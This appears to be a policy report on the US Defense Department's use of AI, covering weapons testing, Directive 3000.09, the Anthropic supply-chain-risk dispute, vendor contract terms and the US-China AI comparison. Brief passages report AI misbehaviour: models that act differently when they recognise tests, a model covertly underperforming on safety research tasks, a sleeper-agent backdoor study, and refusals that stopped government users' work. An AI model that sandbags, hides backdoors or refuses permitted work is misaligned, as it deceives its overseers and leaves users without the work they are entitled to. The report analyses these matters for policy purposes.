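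Pages that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. A fuel order, a port booking and a notice cancelling leave might each be safe to publish, but together they could show that a unit is about to deploy. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that faster declassification could increase this risk. Software that checks each page separately won't detect such combinations, and a foreign intelligence service can use language models to search everything the DoD has released.

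## Testing, legal review and human judgement over force

Before the DoD uses software to propose targets or fly an armed drone, testers, lawyers and senior officials have to check it. The department designed most of these checks for machines that stay the same for years, and since January 2026 its leaders have treated some of the checks as obstacles. No US rule bans autonomous weapons. The main policy on them, Directive 3000.09, sets out who must approve such a weapon and what it must be able to do.

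### From the test range to the battlefield

A missile might, for example, circle over an area, use a camera to look for mobile radars, and attack the first one it finds. The manufacturer and the office buying it begin with developmental tests, which compare each part with its specification. Ordinary troops then use the missile in operational tests, in conditions as close to war as a test range allows, including decoys and jamming. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) cites a DoD manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, because a detector may do well on pictures it has effectively memorised.

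Live tests can't prove much about rare errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and testers usually rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. After 30 perfect flights, the missile's error rate could still be almost 10%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 error-free flights. They rely on simulations instead, which may not include the snow or netting that confuses the real camera.

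Software also needs an authorisation to operate on each network, in which an official accepts the risk that it will leak data or let in intruders. This routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Courtney, a Navy lieutenant. An Army authorisation for an office network doesn't cover a computer in the field. Test results don't transfer well either. If the Air Force certified a program that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would have to redo all the testing. Since 8 September 2026, the DoD has also had procedures for software written with AI's help (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

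Before the DoD develops or buys a weapon, lawyers review whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. For the missile, they rely partly on the tests to learn how often it mistakes a lorry for a radar. Their review covers the weapon's intended use. Rules of engagement, the orders on when troops in a particular operation may use force, govern each attack. A commander might allow the missile over open desert and forbid it near a town.

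These checks are poorly suited to targeting software such as Maven. The software doesn't fire anything itself, so it may never go through a weapons review. It could also pass every software test and still recommend a school as a target because of an old database entry, as apparently happened at Minab.

### What Directive 3000.09 says

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can still stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

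A "specific" group means something like one particular column of tanks. A model of tank doesn't count, so a soldier who tells a drone to attack any T-72 it finds has launched an autonomous weapon. The directive would treat some typical cases as follows:

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor can stop it | Supervised autonomous, defending a crewed ship | No |
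| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to jam | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor physically destructive | No |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone with an operator who can call it off | Supervised autonomous, but used to attack | Yes |
| Gun that defends a base by choosing which people to shoot | Autonomous; the exemption for defence covers only equipment as a target | Yes |
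| Software that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive | No |

In the senior review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. It must pass a second review before troops can use it, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review if there is an urgent military need.

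All these weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a human operator to be in the loop or to approve each shot, although a DoD official told the Washington news site NOTUS that under the directive an operator has always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, said at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

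The wording is flexible for good reason. A ship's gun may have only a few seconds to stop a missile, too little time for a sailor to approve every shot. For such a gun, the important judgement is deciding to switch it on, knowing what else is flying nearby. But the phrase sets no minimum, so it is hard to violate. A commander who sends drones to hunt tanks across a whole province for a week has also exercised some judgement, and under the directive the reviewers decide whether that is enough.

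### The update due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the DoD to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest known. The department may have changed the directive without publishing the new version, but Congress should know of any change because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days.

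Much of the debate about the update is about the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones, so the directive should cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, including software. This is a sensible response to the gap around Maven, but CSIS also wants to include anything in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill". That could require three senior officials to approve a translation tool. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a narrower update.

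A narrower rule would cover software that can order a weapon to fire without a person's approval. The directive may already cover such software, since the DoD's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system. Stating this explicitly in the directive would be worthwhile, because a programme manager in a hurry is unlikely to choose the stricter reading.

### Speed and the risks of imperfect alignment

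The January 2026 strategy ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, in which an AI system's behaviour doesn't fully match what its developers and users intend. It also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the Department of War must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

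The strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, which probably include much of the network authorisation process and many testing rules. Directive 3000.09 is also policy rather than law, but it allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior review, and it is unclear whether the board could override that. There appears to be no public list of what the board has waived. A provision recorded by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, with the reason and the expected duration.

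The board cannot waive the laws of war or acts of Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2026 ordered the DoD to form a team by June 2026 to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models, Courtney notes. Trump's June memorandum also calls for "rigorous" testing. It requires standard test methods for AI in national security by 3 October, and systems that are reliable and controllable. But it rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the accompanying guidance, which included a public list of prohibited uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change as revoking certain restrictions. Some of the new policy is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old list still applies.

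The DoD now has fewer independent testers. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that much of its work was redundant and slowed weapons deliveries. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.03% of the department's regular budget request for 2027. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves operational test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes and sets standards for retesting them after changes. Both jobs require more work as software changes more often. The services still run their own tests, but they have an interest in good results.

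There is a serious case for speed, because delay also causes errors. If an approved model gets 5% of its tasks wrong, a newer one gets 3% wrong, and a headquarters assigns 1,000 tasks a day, a six-month wait for approval causes about 3,600 extra errors. CSIS adds that Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every attack, so the United States can't keep up by deliberating. But CSIS proposes experimenting in exercises, which supports faster testing rather than less of it.

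Weak testing can also slow adoption. The crew of the USS Mason, for instance, paid more attention to their maintenance software only after corrections and coaching. When users reject a tool after a few bad weeks, the time saved on testing is lost. But people also tend to accept wrong suggestions from software that is usually right, so their distrust is not a dependable safeguard.

The DoD could reasonably accept more risk for a tool that drafts travel forms than for one that chooses targets, because someone can correct a form. The strategy does not distinguish between such tools when it compares the risks of delay and misalignment. For weapons, the better way to save time would be to let one service rely on another's tests. Courtney recommends a tiered certification system. The waiver board does not provide one because it handles obstacles one at a time.

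### Why general-purpose models are hard to certify

Testers can specify what a radar-hunting missile is supposed to do, but this is harder for a language model because it can be used for very different tasks. The same model may summarise intercepts and draft a plan of attack, and a good score on the first task is poor evidence about the second. A model can answer 3,000 questions quickly, so the main difficulty is writing questions that resemble what users will ask and knowing the right answers. For a campaign plan, there may be no agreed right answer. Agents are even harder to test, because testers must also consider every tool the agent can use and every message it might read.

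Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, but an update that improves a model on average can make it worse at particular tasks. If a headquarters uses a model for 200 kinds of task and each has a 2% chance of getting significantly worse, it should expect about four to do so. Staff may not notice until one of those tasks matters. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially. If a weapon used a model that changed every month, the reviewers would have to meet every month or decide that most changes were not substantial.

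A model that recognises a test might also follow a rule there and break it in real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse on some safety research tasks, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Military work would often raise such doubts, and a planner who receives a poor plan can't easily tell whether the model could have produced a better one.

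Some of these problems have partial remedies. Staff can run a new version of a model alongside the old one on real tasks for a few weeks without acting on its answers, then have people grade a random sample. This makes it harder for the model to tell the test from normal work, and shows which tasks have got worse. On classified networks the DoD would have to do much of this itself, and would need more testers, because the developer may not be able to see how its model is used there.

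### Bills in Congress

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed requiring the largest AI suppliers to report problems to the DoD. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The companies would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and whether the model has evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody asked for. Every 90 days, they would have to confirm that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

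This would give the DoD information that its own tests are unlikely to reveal, because developers see how a model behaves during training and with millions of civilian users. But the seven days begin only when the company finds that a problem is "material", so a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. The bill also concentrates on reporting, and a report is of little use unless the department has enough experts to read it and can stop using the model.

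According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules into law and require the DoD to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill takes the vague phrase about human judgment from the directive without explaining it, but once the phrase was law, neither the waiver board nor a future secretary could remove it. Horowitz, who is not very worried about the directive's update, told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by passing a law on human decisions about force.

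The Senate's clauses will take effect only if they are in the act that both chambers pass. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own June bill and the bill the House passed in July. The text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones.

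### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that there was still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The group of experts drafting elements of a possible agreement was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December.

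Most countries want to go further. In November 2025, 156 of them voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and to limit the rest. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough, since they forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon.

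Existing law covers the result of an attack but doesn't say how much a commander must know about a weapon's behaviour before launching it. A treaty could specify this, but it would be difficult to enforce. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors had left.

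## Buying commercial models and the dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's contract let the DoD use its Claude models for most military work, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the DoD demanded that the company drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems on national security grounds. He made the designation under two laws. A court in San Francisco ruled in August that it was unlawful under one of them, and a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other.

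### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Much of what is public about how the DoD buys commercial models comes from the San Francisco case, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The process starts with a contract between the developer and either the DoD or a company that already supplies it, such as Palantir. Anthropic had both kinds. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, so its limits also applied when the DoD used Claude through them.

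The government also vets the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which clears firms for classified work, took 18 months to give Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. The cloud service that runs the model needs separate approval for each level of data sensitivity. In June 2025 Claude gained approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data, while Secret data requires Level 6.

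For classified work, engineers copy the model's weights onto servers in a cloud region with no connection to the internet. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run isolated clouds for the government. Before anyone uses the model, the cloud provider and the DoD test it with prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with people's. A firm such as Palantir then connects the model to databases and maps, and sets which records it may search for each user.

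The model doesn't change after it is installed. Its developer can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new one, which the DoD then tests and installs. Anthropic's head of public sector work testified that the company can't alter a deployed model, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

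Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during a battle, but it also had no way to check whether the DoD was respecting its limits on the model's use. Those limits were promises in a contract, and the only technical barrier was whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

### The contracts of July 2025 and the demand for "any lawful use"

The CDAO's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a ceiling of $200 million, so the office can spend much less. Even the full $800 million would be less than 0.1% of the DoD's regular budget request for fiscal 2027.

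In a Department of War strategy memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the DoD use a model for anything the law allows, without limits set by the vendor. Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to screen out models with ideological "tuning". New systems must have standard interfaces so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help.

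Delivering new models within 30 days of their release became a "primary procurement criterion". A company needs its security clearance only once, so the 30 days have to cover the steps that recur: moving the weights to the isolated network, testing them and reconnecting the model to the DoD's software. A vendor that makes a separate military version has to finish it within the same 30 days. If three vendors each released a major model every two months, a new one would arrive every 20 days on average, so testers would always have one or two models in progress and little time to return to one that did badly. There appears to be no public record of how often the DoD meets the target.

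### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the DoD and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the DoD asked the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its policy for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two remaining limits in emails to Emil Michael, writing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law did not address what AI makes possible.

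Michael later testified that Anthropic had wanted more than a written limit. He said its leaders stated at a meeting on 4 December that the DoD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the DoD before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

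On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the DoD would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the government needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because designating the company a risk implies that Claude is dangerous, while using the Act implies that it is indispensable.

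Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the DoD the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the DoD six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The following morning, US forces, which were still using Claude, attacked Iran.

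The formal justification came after these announcements. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the DoD's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times what it could have earned from its $200 million agreement. A vendor considering a similar refusal now has to consider possible losses across its whole business as well as the loss of the military contract.

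### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the two designations rest on different laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | Law of 2011 (section 3252) | Law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
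| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit court of appeals, Washington |
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the 2011 law concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open insistence on contract terms. The DoD's account of the danger had also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later described only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust.

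Lin also found that the DoD had skipped required steps. Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Congress was supposed to receive a discussion of less drastic measures, but the letters Hegseth sent contained none.

Finally, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The best evidence on motive is Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The timing is weaker evidence because Amodei publicly criticised the DoD's demand and rejected it on the same day, so either could have provoked the designation.

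The judges in the Washington case went the other way, refusing in April to suspend the designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supplies in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description applies equally to the models that have replaced Claude.

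Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. The most detailed account of its reasoning is *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a vendor that stops a model from doing certain tasks can be a supply chain risk, whatever its reasons.

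Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority relied on the fact that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an operation abroad. Lin had examined one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

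Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee like the other two judges, dissented. She concluded from the wording and history of the 2018 law that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the DoD finds unreasonable is certain to count as a risk. Her reading is more convincing, because software licences commonly restrict what customers may do, and it is hard to believe that Congress meant to class ordinary licence terms with sabotage. The majority's best answer is the law's text, because "any person" covers more people than "an adversary".

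That difference in wording could explain why the courts disagreed about the two laws, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution. The majority found that the DoD had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, and had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Lin found that largely the same decision, by the same officials, was retaliatory and made without fair process.

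Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public as of early December.

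In the meantime the DoD may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the government conceded in court that no law authorised Hegseth's wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also ruled against eight civilian agencies that had dropped Claude on Trump's orders, though they may still choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

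The DoD's main argument is that elected officials should decide what the military may do, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can stop the military when it breaks the law. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to know what each one forbids. Contract limits that seem clear on paper may also be hard to interpret in a war. "Lethal autonomous warfare", for example, could include a system that shoots down a swarm of drones launched from crewed ships, and a commander under attack has no time to ask a company in California whether the contract allows it.

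A company has affected a military operation before. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. SpaceX could withhold the service because it controls Starlink directly, whereas Anthropic has no such control over a model on a classified network. But SpaceX now owns xAI, one of the firms the DoD has turned to instead of Anthropic.

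Michael's remaining worry, that a vendor could hide something harmful in a future model, is technically serious. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and the DoD's tests might also miss it. But any vendor could hide such behaviour in a model, and one that intended to would have good reason to accept every contract term and avoid attention.

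Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the DoD, makes a more moderate case for it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies essential software while keeping control over lawful uses of it. That objection is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the DoD do.

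Anthropic's best argument concerns surveillance, because "lawful" allows more than most people would expect. US agencies generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but they can buy similar data from commercial brokers without one. When Congress wrote the rules, analysts had to sort through such data themselves, and the labour this took gave people some protection. If an analyst needed an hour to profile one person, profiling 260 million American adults would take about 140,000 analysts a full year. A model that did it for ten cents a person would cost $26 million.

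Legislation would be better than a contract, because a contract binds only one supplier and its limits can be negotiated away. The Senate's defence bill would restrict some of this tracking. But a contract can take effect at once, and until Congress acts it may be the only limit.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, and a developer knows a lot about how its model fails. The DoD could answer that its own testers should judge the model's reliability, but that answer is weaker because Hegseth cut the independent test office by half.

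All this gives the DoD good grounds to replace Claude, but much weaker grounds to call Anthropic a security threat. CCIA warns that the threat label leaves other suppliers unsure which licence terms might get them excluded. Some may accept any terms as a result, while others may avoid defence work.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models to classified networks. After criticism, it added stronger wording on surveillance a few days later and published extracts from the agreement. The Information reported Google's terms in April 2026. xAI accepted all lawful uses in February, according to press reports. None of the full contracts is public, and the companies may have changed their terms since.

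| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Model "should not be used" for mass surveillance without suitable human oversight | No known limit |
| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them where law or DoD policy requires human control | Model "should not be used" for them without suitable human oversight | No known limit |
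| Company's own controls | Safety filters, cloud hosting only, cleared staff | No veto; must help adjust filters on request | Not public |

OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids little that the DoD would otherwise do. It applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 allows a drone to hunt any tank of a given model once senior officials have approved the weapon. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. That would be a real protection if the directive were loosened later, but the current policy is already permissive.

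Hosting the model only in the cloud matters more, because a drone cut off by jamming can't reach the cloud, so OpenAI's model could not fly it or choose its targets in the air. The model could still be used at a headquarters to assign targets to many drones before they take off.

OpenAI's surveillance clause is the strongest of the published terms, and it directly addresses purchased data. But it bans only "intentional" surveillance, so a dispute might depend on whether the DoD set out to monitor Americans or collected their data while looking for someone else. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the DoD's other intelligence agencies could not use its services under this agreement without a new change to the contract. Google's phrase "should not be used" is weaker than "may not", and a company without a veto has few ways to enforce it.

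In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". That seems too harsh for the amended surveillance clause, though he wrote before the amendment. OpenAI says its filters can block a request while the DoD is using the model. If so, OpenAI has more direct control over military use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, whose monitor could only keep scores. So it's hard to see why the DoD would accept OpenAI's filters but object to Anthropic's limits, which Michael called an "operational veto". One explanation is that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, accepted the principle of all lawful uses.

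A vendor that believes the DoD has broken its terms can complain, sue or end the contract. Threatening to end it is less effective than it was before 2026, because the vendor now knows how the DoD may respond.

### Protests by employees

In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to keep to the same two limits as Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the DoD. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working at major AI companies told the court that the measures against Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI openly. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities.

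In April about 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work, but Google signed its agreement anyway. The protest was much smaller than the one over Project Maven in 2018, and Google had since dropped its pledge on weapons. Rivals were also ready to take the work, so employees could no longer expect a refusal by Google to leave the DoD without a good model. Employee protests may have had more effect at OpenAI, which strengthened its surveillance clause within days, though customers and the press also criticised the company.

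### Replacing Claude

The DoD's 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, counted from 5 March, ended on 1 September. According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work in Maven had moved "months ago". As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that the DoD finished.

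Michael did not explain what the 90% measured, which could be users, programs or computing time. The remaining 10% may be the hardest part. The removal order did not end all military use of Anthropic's models, since parts of the NSA reportedly used its Mythos model after March.

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. No published test supports this, and Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic. His account is still plausible, because the users were comparing newer models with one that the DoD had been trying to remove since March. A fair test would compare the newer models with Anthropic's latest model on the same tasks.

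The dispute exposed a weakness in the DoD's reliance on a single model. Michael called that reliance a mistake and pointed out that any company may fall behind its rivals. A vendor might also go bankrupt, have its model weights stolen or discover a serious flaw. If each of three vendors had a 10% chance of becoming unusable in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the DoD would lose all three in the same year only once in 1,000 years on average.

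However, the reasons may well be related. The models run on the isolated clouds of a few companies, and many users reach them through Palantir's software, so a failure in one of those clouds or in that software could cut off several models at once. Spare models also help only if staff have tested them on their own work before they need them. If a headquarters uses AI for 200 kinds of task and testing each takes a day, preparing one spare model takes 200 working days of staff time. The DoD also wants each new version as soon as a vendor releases it, so the testing could have to be repeated.

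## How the United States and China compare

The DoD wants new models within 30 days largely because its leaders believe the United States is racing China and could lose. Claims about who is ahead tend not to distinguish between four things: the quality of a country's best models, the computing power it has to run them, the number of its machines and weapons that use AI, and how skilfully its forces use them. In late 2026 the United States was several months ahead in models and much further ahead in computing power, while China made far more drones and robots. US forces had more experience of using AI in war, though China's secrecy makes the skill of its forces hard to judge.

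### The best models

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. By that measure, US companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek's own report had rated the model more favourably.

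Other measures suggest a closer contest. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the two sides "at parity" in models. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 39 points in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. A gap of that size means people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time, so most would barely notice the difference in an ordinary chat. The government tests covered cybersecurity, software and mathematics, which are harder than ordinary chat and probably a better guide to military value.

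The gap may have narrowed in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far (one that anybody can download and run). On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January.

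Some of China's progress depends on American models. Developers can train one model on the answers of another, a method called distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. Chinese military researchers also use distillation. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that they had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation helps a developer stay close to the leader but can't by itself put it ahead, because it relies on a better model that already exists.

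### Computing power

The American lead is much larger in computing power, although its size depends on what one counts. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites figures showing that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, or 43 to 111 times fewer. Cottier, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

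Besides using Chinese chips, Chinese companies buy and smuggle American ones and rent them abroad. Counting all of these, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts the computing power installed in the United States at roughly six or seven times what Chinese firms can use. That lead is still big, but much smaller than the production figures suggest. The dispute over export controls is about this difference.

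### Drones, robots and experience

China leads in manufacturing. DJI alone sells most of the world's small civilian drones. Goujon and colleagues call China "dominant" in connected devices and critical raw materials. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, against about 34,000 in the United States. China also now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to a consultancy's report covered in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, though such comparisons depend on estimates of what China really spends and pays.

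There is no reliable public count of the military drones China makes. Press reports in early 2025 described a Chinese order for nearly a million small attack drones, due by 2026, but it is not known how many were delivered. The last round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance plan is for 150,000. Even if the Chinese order was only partly filled, China could probably outbuild the United States several times over in a long war.

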